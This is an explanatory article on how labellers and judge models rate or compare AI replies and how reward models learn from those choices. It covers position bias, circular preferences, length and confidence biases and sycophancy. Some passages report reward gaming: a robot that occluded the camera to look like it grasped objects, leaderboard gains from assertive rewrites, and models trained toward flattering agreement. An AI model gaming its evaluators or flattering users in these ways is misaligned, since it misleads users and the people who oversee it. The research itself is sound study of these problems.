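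Ratings did have an advantage in training. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then measured how each model's scores correlated with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. A good reward model gives lower scores to translations that need more edits, so the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Using the reward models to train a translation system raised its BLEU score (out of 100) from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

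The gap was much the same when a program that knew the reference translations supplied the feedback, with scores of 28.2 and 27.8. This suggests that ratings helped mainly because they gave the reward model more to learn from, not because people rated more reliably than they compared. Both correlations are weak, however, and the results depend on similarity to a reference, which can penalise good translations. Ratings also gave disappointing results in an earlier project, which trained on 148,000 ratings of translated product titles, made on a five-star scale by users of a shopping site. The researchers blamed unreliable ratings.

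### When the two methods disagree

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing, converting a pair's ratings into an order should usually give the same winner as asking directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For each of 500 pairs, four crowdworkers chose the better reply or called the two equal. Another group rated each reply by itself from 1 to 7, with four people per reply. Both groups had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. The researchers combined the answers of three people for each item, with these results:

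| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: reply 1 better | Comparison: reply 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Reply 1 rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Reply 2 rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for only 41% of pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The methods produced opposite winners in the remaining 14%, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

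Much of this conflict is probably ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers gave the ratings and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also found that one worker's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed about 63% of the time (40.6 + 45.0/2), so the two methods matched each other about as well as people using a single method did. If the kind of question made no difference, they should have agreed slightly more often, because combining three people's answers on both sides removes some of the noise. The kind of question therefore probably had some effect, but a smaller one than the 59% of conflicting pairs suggests.

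In one of the reversals, workers who compared the replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated them one at a time marked the dense reply down heavily for its density and because they thought it ignored the instructions. They gave the dull reply an average rating for partly following the instructions.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation, for a young child, of why the sky is blue. Reply A consists of two plain sentences about air scattering blue light in all directions. Reply B has seven sentences, covering wavelengths, the size of air molecules and red sunsets. A labeller would give them these marks out of 7:

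| | Follows the request | Interesting and informative | Overall if the request counts for 70% | Overall if the request counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 6 | 3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Reply B | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

A labeller who sees one reply at a time can compare it only with the request, and may give the request a weight of 70%. Reply A then wins by 5.1 to 4.2. A labeller who sees both replies together notices how much more Reply B explains. If the weight of the request falls to 40%, Reply B wins by 5.4 to 4.2. With these marks, Reply B wins whenever that weight is below 4/7, or about 57%. Neither result is wrong, because the instructions didn't say how much each quality matters.

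Whether people judge replies by rating or comparing them can also change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5. For each new prompt, Alpaca generated 64 replies, and a reward model selected the one it scored highest. The researchers then measured how often people preferred that reply to one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies, selecting with the ratings-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 39.2%, and selecting with the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people rated replies, the gains were 5 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 points with the comparison-trained one.

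### Position bias

Comparisons have a problem that ratings of single texts can't have. A judge may favour a text because it comes first or second, whatever it contains. This position bias is well documented in judge models. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, correct for it by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

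$$P(\text{first text wins}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first text's score minus the second's, $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability as before, and $\beta$ is the judge's bias towards the first position. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the judge picks the first of two equally good texts 62% of the time.

If text A is better than text B by 0.5, an unbiased judge would choose A 62% of the time. The biased judge chooses it 73% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is about 62%, so asking in both orders almost exactly cancels the bias. This is now a common precaution with judge models, though it doubles the number of judgments. With human labellers, researchers usually show the texts in random order. Individual verdicts may still be biased, but on average the bias favours neither source of texts.

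Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare every pair in both orders and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed. They found that 47% of pairs were ties, all of which must have come from changed verdicts because the prompt allowed only two answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result shows how much inconsistency a study can miss if it uses only one order. A tie of this kind may mean only that the judge was inconsistent, not that the replies were equally good.

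### Irrelevant differences

Judging in both orders doesn't help when something irrelevant in the text itself sways the judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep the factual content unchanged, including any errors. They then tested whether the rewrites changed the verdicts of four open judge models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

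One test used existing replies to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a common set of test questions for chatbots. The judge models first gave verdicts on pairs of replies. The researchers then rewrote the losing reply and asked again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the two replies directly, and in about 9% when they rated each reply from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all four judge models and all three kinds of rewriting.

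These flips are not necessarily errors, because nobody had established which replies were better, and a more assertive version may also be clearer. Another test used rules that a program could check. Each of its 400 prompts included three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or using certain keywords, and the judge models had to assess only the formatting. When both replies followed all the rules, the judges rated them equally in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. When the same judges compared these replies, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed ties.

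Being hard to sway is useful only if a judge can still tell better replies from worse ones. Ratings still picked out the better reply when the other one broke the rules, and their accuracy hardly changed when the researchers made the rule-breaking reply more assertive. The same change made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the reply broke only one or two rules.

Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six models whose replies are in MT-Bench, then made the three lowest-ranked models' replies more assertive. Those three rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons but much less in the one based on ratings. A developer could therefore improve a model's leaderboard position by changing its tone. The evidence covers only one criterion, following instructions, and does not include OpenAI's models as judges, partly because of their strong position bias.

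### A second text as an anchor

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports that seeing two texts together improved judgements. The researchers collected 6,423 pairs of replies in 47 languages and regional varieties. Native speakers rated each reply from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone and local facts, using a rubric (a written list of criteria) for each. Agreement between raters was high, with an alpha of 0.84, which shows that people can rate consistently with detailed criteria and careful screening, although alphas from different tasks aren't strictly comparable.

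Eight judge models then rated the replies in a test set, either one at a time or with both replies to a prompt side by side. They gave a separate rating to each reply in both cases, and the researchers worked out from the ratings which reply had won or whether it was a tie. The table shows how often this matched the human result for three of the models:

| Judge model | One reply at a time | Side by side |
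|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41% | 57% |
| o3 | 45% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 59% |

All eight models improved, by 10 to 18 percentage points, and also came closer to the exact human ratings. Showing a model three replies with their correct ratings before it judged a single reply helped much less than showing it the other, unrated reply. Rubrics helped more when the models saw one reply at a time, raising agreement by 2.5 points on average, compared with about 1 point when they rated replies side by side. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that judges do better when they can compare a reply with a rubric or another reply.

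Part of the improvement may simply have come from showing the side-by-side judges both replies together, as the human raters they had to match had seen them. Bansal and colleagues' results show that such a match can matter, since their comparison-trained reward model had a clear lead only when people judged by comparing.

The results of Tripathi and Whitehouse are compatible if a second text has two effects. First, it gives the labeller a reference point. A labeller may not know whether a Portuguese reply deserves a 3 or a 4 for fluency until they see a more natural one next to it. Second, it draws attention to whatever differs between the texts. That helps when they differ in the quality the judge has to assess, as many of the MENLO replies did. But in the formatting test, both replies followed the rules, so the most noticeable remaining difference was tone, and the judge models picked a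 winner by tone.

The two experiments also differed in that Tripathi and colleagues asked for one verdict on the pair, while Whitehouse and colleagues asked for two ratings. Neither tested whether irrelevant features sway side-by-side ratings, so it's unclear whether the distraction comes from seeing another text or from having to choose. In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues report side-by-side ratings for 500 pairs, which conflicted with the ratings of single replies in 58% of cases, about as often as direct comparisons did. Seeing the other reply may therefore matter more than the form of the answer, although ordinary disagreement could account for much of this figure too.

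### The same features, scored both ways

Most of these experiments check judgements against other judgements. Arnaudo and colleagues had an outside result to predict. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and give an award to replies that change their minds. GPT-5.4 mini scored replies on features such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. In one version it rated each reply from 0 to 10 on every feature. In the other it compared replies on every feature, and a Bradley–Terry model with the position term turned the verdicts into scores. A simple statistical model then used the scores to predict which of two replies had won the award:

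| Features | Accuracy with ratings | Accuracy with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 29 features found by comparing replies | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| The 16 most reliable of these | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| 16 features proposed by a model that saw no replies | 61.3% | 61.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so there is no measurable difference in accuracy. Comparisons kept the features more distinct. The 16 reliable features varied like about eight unrelated ones when scored by comparison, and like six or seven when scored by rating. But each new reply needed 16 comparisons with replies that already had scores, while a single request produced all its ratings.

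The researchers also tested the scores on 200 artificial job application letters with planted traits, such as years of experience. On the same set of features, the average correlation with the traits was 0.85 for scores from comparisons and 0.79 for single ratings. Averaging several ratings, each from a slightly different prompt, raised the ratings' correlation to 0.87. The comparisons had some advantage because the researchers had used them to decide which features were reliable enough to keep. Repeating ratings can therefore offset much of the noise in single ratings, though the scores from comparisons still separated the traits more cleanly.

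### Which tasks suit which method?

The evidence favors ratings when a judge can check each text against clear requirements, such as formatting rules. Judge models that rated replies one at a time were much harder to distract than those that compared pairs, and a rubric made their ratings more accurate. In one small experiment, a translation system trained on ratings did slightly better than one trained on comparisons. Ratings are also the natural choice for selecting replies across many prompts or finding the prompts where every reply is bad.

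For fluency, tone and other qualities that are hard to place on a scale, the evidence favours showing both texts together. It doesn't favour asking only which is better, because the MENLO judges rated each reply. Labellers who see both texts can rate each one with little extra reading, and the ratings also give some idea of how strong the preference is. Judge models should be shown each pair in both orders.

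The strongest practical argument for comparing texts without rating them comes from long training runs in which the policy keeps improving. A labeller's standards may rise over the months, but the same standards apply to both texts in a pair, so the comparison stays usable. OpenAI distrusted ratings for this reason in 2019, and the reason remains plausible, although nobody has published figures on how much labellers' standards change.

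For open-ended requests such as stories and advice, none of these experiments shows which method comes closer to real quality, because none had an independent measure of it. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason for also using ratings to test a model trained on comparisons, since a large lead under one method can disappear under the other.

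## Can a single score put all answers in order?

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt one number, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. But labellers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores can fit all three choices. Circular preferences like these are called intransitive.

### Two ways to make a circle

Suppose someone asks why their bread didn't rise and gets three answers. Answer A is accurate but long. Answer B is very short and mostly right, but rather curt. Answer C is friendly and fairly short, but blames the wrong ingredient. Here are their marks out of 3:

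| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a labeller compares answers on accuracy, tone and brevity, and picks the one that is better on more of these criteria. The labeller could choose A over B for accuracy and tone, B over C for accuracy and brevity, and C over A for brevity and tone. No single score can put the three answers in an order that matches all of these choices.

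This circle comes from counting criteria. If the labeller instead gave each criterion a fixed weight and added up the marks, every answer would have a total, and preferences based on those totals couldn't form a circle. But seeing a second text can shift the weights, so they may change from one pair to the next.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for circles of this kind in test results for language models. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it searched for three models and three measures such that each model beat the next, and the last beat the first, on most of the measures. The measures came from a list of six, including accuracy, running time and length of output, which gives 20 possible sets of three. The search found at least one circle in 51 subjects. Because a single circle in any of the 20 sets was enough for a subject to count, this shows how easy circles are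 to find when criteria compete, but not how common they are.

A circle can also appear when every labeller is consistent. Suppose Ana cares most about accuracy and ranks the answers A, B, C. Ben cares most about brevity and ranks them B, C, A. Chloe cares most about tone and ranks them C, A, B. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a circle although nobody's own preferences do. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections.

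*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated random mixes of labellers holding the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of the mixes produced a circle, in which most labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This figure is only a rough guide, because real labellers often share some standards, which would make circles rarer.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit does with a circle

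Suppose each comparison goes to Ana, Ben or Chloe at random, so that A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A two-thirds of the time. For the Bradley–Terry model to predict two-thirds, the winner must lead by log 2, or about 0.69. But whatever the scores are,

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

and the three leads would have to add up to 2.08. If the model fits the first two pairs exactly, A leads C by 1.39, and the model predicts that labellers choose A over C 80% of the time. They actually do so 33% of the time. The average loss per comparison is then 0.81, compared with 0.69 when all three scores are equal.

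Equal scores are the best fit. When labellers compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each answer's overall share of wins. Here each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so it wins half overall, and only equal scores predict this for all three. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, even though one answer in each pair won two-thirds of the comparisons. Training a policy on these scores would not teach it to favour any of the answers.

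The result changes if labellers never compare one of the pairs. The model can then fit the other two pairs exactly, but which answer it ranks first depends on which pair is missing, even though the labellers' preferences are the same. Without C against A, it ranks the answers A, B, C. Without A against B, it puts B first, and without B against C, it puts C first.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a more general result. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real choice probabilities, measured by the average KL divergence over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores fits the probabilities exactly, training will recover those scores with enough data. Otherwise, it will approach the closest fit, but some error will remain however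 many comparisons people make.

They tested this on artificial data with 16 items. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry assumption held and 6.6 points when it didn't. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so scores that settle as data accumulates don't show that the assumption is true.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently. A developer could arrange this by having one model write good answers and another write bad ones. If someone instead edits the rejected answer to make the preferred one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for that data.

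### How often do judge models go in circles?

A judge that tossed a coin for each of three pairs would produce a circle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible results are circles. Several projects have measured how far judge models stay below this:

- Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare replies from three models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a common test set.
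- Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents.
- Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on long answers to questions.

| Judge model | What it compared | Circles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Replies to instructions | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Replies to instructions | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
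| Llama-3.1-70B | Coherence of summaries | 0.8% | Gupta and Kumar |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Coherence of summaries | 4.1% | Gupta and Kumar |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. The rates for long answers aren't directly comparable with the others, because Jahan and colleagues left out sets of three in which the first two verdicts had already ruled out a circle. All of these judges are older or smaller than the best models of 2026.

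Circular preferences were more common when the answers were close in quality. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 4.0% when the three models being compared clearly differed and 8.5% when they were about equally good. Position bias explained some of these circular preferences. Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced them by 17% to 44%, but some remained even when the order didn't change any verdict. Having the judge reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more circular preferences.

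Gupta and Kumar point out that low averages can hide problems with particular documents. Eight summaries form 56 sets of three, and between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one circle when the criterion was coherence. The number of sets per document partly explains these figures. If circles occurred independently at Llama's rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the actual 33%. At Mistral's rate of 4.1%, about 90% would, but only 50% did. Mistral's circles were therefore concentrated in fewer documents, and in the worst one, 30% of the sets of three were circles.

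For people, the evidence is less direct. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, cite several studies in which human choices, including moral ones, fitted a consistent order once the researchers allowed for random variation. None of the three projects in the table measured how often people go in circles when they compare texts, although Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains 1.3 million human choices. Such circles may well be rare, but these studies can't confirm that.

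### One order with noise, or several orders?

Choices can contradict a single score without going in a circle. Suppose a judge chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. How often it should choose A over C depends on what we assume about its preferences:

| Assumption | Required rate for A over C |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit one order | At least 50% |
| Each choice follows one of several consistent rankings | At least 80% |
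| Each choice follows one ranking, with independent random noise | At least 90% |
| The Bradley–Terry model | 98.8% |

The second row holds because any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. If 10% of rankings put B above A and 10% put C above B, at most 20% can put C above A. A judge that chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time has a majority order but fails the other three tests.

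Wasson and colleagues applied the first two tests to the moral choices of five models, including GPT-5.2. Each model read pairs of short scenes, each showing a breach of one of seven moral principles, and chose the worse breach. The majority choices fitted one order in 36 of 60 sets of choices (60%), but only 13 sets (22%) fitted a mixture of rankings. A set fails the first test if even one of its 35 groups of three principles forms a circle, so a 40% failure rate doesn't mean that 40% of the groups were circles. The orders were also unstable, as the ranking or its violations changed in 26 of 30 cases when the researchers swapped which scene came first.

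They also found that averaging can create an order. When they averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top. For three of those four, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Xu and colleagues also found no circles among 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions. Averaging makes a ranking of models more usable, but it doesn't mean that the verdicts on individual replies were consistent.

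Chawla and colleagues tested the third assumption on seven open models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly every combination of model and task, no single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices. For example, one model chose in a circle, sacrificing a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers suggest that each model draws on several consistent rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

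This result is compatible with the 22% that Wasson and colleagues found, because the two projects tested different things. A mixture of rankings can predict choices better than a single ranking and still fail an exact test. Answers that fit several rankings also don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about half-lives fitted about four rankings, although only one ranking of half-lives is correct, so the cause there must be patchy knowledge or some other inconsistency. For many people's pooled answers to the car dilemmas, the estimate was about 2.6 rankings.

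### Why labellers disagree, and what happens to the minority

A single score does more or less harm depending on why labellers disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, most disagreement came from unclear requests and personal taste.

Labeling mistakes do the least harm, because extra labels cancel many of them out. Close answers can still form circles by chance, but these should become rarer as more labels are added.

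Labellers can read an unclear request as different tasks. If a user asks for help with a cover letter, some labellers may look for advice and others for a finished letter. The score then reflects how many labellers read the request each way. Asking the user what they want would be more useful, because labellers would then know which task to judge.

Extra labels can't settle differences in taste or values, and with three or more answers they may confirm a Condorcet circle.

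A single score also can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a sharp disagreement between labellers. Suppose labellers choose reply A over reply B 60% of the time. Every labeller might find the two nearly equal and pick A slightly more often, or 60% of labellers might always want A while the other 40% always want B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in both cases.

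Training then amplifies the majority's preference. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a lead of 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies the original model's odds of A over B by about 58. If the original model wrote the two equally often, and we ignore all other replies, the trained policy writes A 98% of the time. This hardly matters in the first case, where nobody minds much, but in the second, 40% of people almost never get the reply they want.

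### Giving each answer more than one number

The most direct way to represent circular preferences is to train a model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. It can learn any pattern of preferences, but it has to run on every pair. Comparing ten answers takes 45 predictions instead of ten scores, or 90 if the model runs on each pair in both orders to control for position bias.

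Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost with their general preference model, which gives each answer a list of numbers, called a vector, instead of one score. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers and can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. If $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$'s arrow and $\theta_i$ its angle, then the model predicts

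$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\ell_i\, \ell_j \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)\big)$$

An answer therefore beats any other answer whose arrow is less than half a turn ahead of its own. Suppose the arrows for A, B and C all have length 0.89 and point to 0°, 120° and 240°. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so the expression in brackets is about 0.69 for A against B, B against C and C against A. The model predicts a 67% chance of winning in each case, which matches Ana, Ben and Chloe's choices. If the second number is the same in every vector, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

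In the model, swapping two answers exactly reverses the preference, which removes position bias from its predictions. It reads each answer once, so the computation grows with the number of answers, as with a single score. On a dataset the researchers built to contain circular preferences, it was almost always right, while Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than guessing. It also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But RewardBench tests separate pairs, so that gain may come from a more flexible model and not from representing circular preferences.

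Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in this approach. Suppose a fourth answer to the bread question is accurate, short and friendly, and beats all the others. Its arrow would have to lie less than half a turn behind A, B and C at once, which is impossible because they are spread around the whole circle. Longer vectors solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there is some circle for which no such winner fits. They therefore add an ordinary score to the vector:

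$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big((r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}\big)$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the circular part. The fourth answer gets a high score $r$, and the vectors handle the circle among the rest. This costs one extra number per answer. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, the combined model improved on both earlier models, in one case by 1.23%. On artificial data that mixed an order with circles, it also learned faster and more accurately than vectors alone.

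Neither model helps the minority in the 60/40 example. Both predict the share of people who will prefer A, which is 60% whether opinion is mild or sharply divided.

### Training a policy to win against alternatives

Even with a model that represents circles, it isn't obvious what to train the policy to do, because every answer in a circle loses to another one. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and a preference model predicts which answer people would prefer. The goal is

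$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which means choosing the policy $\pi$ that does best against its most successful opponent $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing its answers.

In the bread example, a policy that always gives answer A loses two-thirds of its contests against one that always gives C. The best policy gives each answer a third of the time. It wins half its contests whatever the opponent does, just as random play does in rock, paper, scissors. As a result, users who ask the same question get different answers.

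Nash learning doesn't require answers to have an order, but it assumes that the preference model predicts people's choices accurately. Training also has to compare the policy's answers with those of an opponent that usually changes too. In Munos and colleagues' work on summaries, the preference model was a language model that read the source text with two summaries and output 1 or 2 to indicate the better one.

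Huang and colleagues' version starts with the ordinary score and gradually brings in the circular part. It outperformed an earlier game-based method that used either a Bradley–Terry model or the vectors alone. It won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length. Small gains on this benchmark need some caution because it compares every model with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 models as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

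Nash learning doesn't protect minority preferences either. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the policy with the best guaranteed result always gives A. Only a KL penalty or some other added rule would make it sometimes give B.

### Keeping several rankings

A third approach keeps several sets of scores, one for each group of similar judgements. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model first picks a ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then makes a Bradley–Terry choice using that ranking's scores $\theta_k$:

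$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the probability that a choice is a coin toss instead of a real choice. The sharply divided group of labellers would have one ranking with weight 0.6 and another with weight 0.4. Patterns across many pairs can reveal such a division, but comparisons of a single pair can't.

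The method assumes that each ranking is consistent and that there are only a few rankings. It also needs a lot of data. Chawla and colleagues had models judge every pair among 50 items repeatedly, with four wordings of the question and with each pair in both orders. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less reliable with five, and some fits to real data did not converge properly. The researchers used the method to describe preferences and did not train a policy on the result. A developer who did would still have to decide which ranking to follow for which user.

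Other reward models give separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and tone. Huang and colleagues point out that many of these models then combine the scores into one total, which again puts all answers in a single order. Researchers have also proposed predicting a range of scores for each answer. A wide range could mark an answer as disputed, but the policy would still need a rule for handling disputed answers.

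### When one score is enough

Despite these limits, there is a good case for the single score. Circles were rare with the better judges, and removing them brought little benefit. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible to remove every circle from the rankings of summaries. Compared with counting wins, this improved agreement with human rankings for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for the other two. The Bradley–Terry model agreed with human rankings exactly as well as counting wins did for all four judges.

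Single scores also work well for ranking whole models. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models with one another and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The resulting ranking had a 96.4% correlation with human votes, against 95.0% for the usual method of comparing each model with a fixed opponent. The remaining inconsistencies were small. In one case, the other win rates implied that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and it won 72%.

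Circular preferences are most common among answers of nearly equal quality. Choosing the wrong one of these answers also matters least, as long as labellers really find them nearly equal. A single score is therefore a reasonable simplification for happy story continuations or ordinary summaries, and the reported gains from more complex models are modest.

A low rate of circular preferences is weak evidence that one score is enough for requests that divide people by their values. If people split 60/40 over whether to tell a pet owner how to hit a dog, there is no circle and the Bradley–Terry model fits the split perfectly, even though 40% of them prefer the lower-scored answer.

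## When is the preferred text not the one closer to the goal?

In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The labellers saw a flat picture with little sense of depth, and their choices rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI kept the labellers' question the same and solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

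Text can hide much more from a labeller than a camera angle can. Labellers often can't tell from the page alone whether a text is true or complete, and advice to leave a job may turn out badly a year after a labeller approved it. They then judge by what they can see, such as how long the text is, how confident it sounds, and whether it agrees with the person who asked. Labellers in the 2019 summary experiments used a similar shortcut when they chose copied sentences.

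These signs are often useful. A long answer may well be more complete, and an expert has good reason to sound sure. This makes it hard to show that a labeller made a mistake, so the better studies need a way to separate the sign from the quality it suggests.

### Longer answers

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, uses ties to test whether length influences the judge's choice. When people had called two replies equally good but the judge model picked a winner, it picked the longer reply in 68.7% of cases. If length had no influence, the figure should be near 50%. The figure was 53.6% in Yoruba and 79.4% in Spanish.

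The bias toward longer replies varies between judge models. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer replies 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less. But people are an imperfect baseline, because they may have the same bias. When judging the relevance of replies in Hindi, people preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time, though length should have little to do with relevance.

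Training can amplify even a small bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which a slight bias towards long replies in the preference data became a dramatic one in the trained model. The KL penalty formula that turned a 60% preference into 98% of the trained model's replies shows how this can happen. If labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, and $\beta$ is again 0.1, a model that wrote the two equally often before training will write the longer one 88% of the time afterwards.

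Length bias is hard to remove because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that Bu and colleagues tested in 2025. Both weakened the link between length and score but also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts where people wanted the longer reply, the failure rate more than doubled.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be lengthened or shortened and stay correct. An older reward model scored wordy answers higher, while some of the newest overcorrected and penalised them. Under the paper's sensible standard for a good reward model, length may matter in general, but wordiness alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

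### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, including factual ones. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

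The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They found more errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, apparently because they took hesitation as a sign of error. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts than in the texts without a tone instruction, because the cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

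Hosking and colleagues also found that refusing to answer lowered a text's overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but this doesn't show which caused which, since better texts may sound more assertive.

To check crowdworkers' attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a reply to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a text inaccurate. They seem to have found more kinds of fault in a text once they had a poor opinion of it.

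These results all come from ratings and yes-or-no marks, so comparisons didn't cause them. Comparisons have the same problem, though, since the judge models in 2025 changed their verdicts after an assertive rewrite. The researchers have much weaker evidence about training. They found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

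### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

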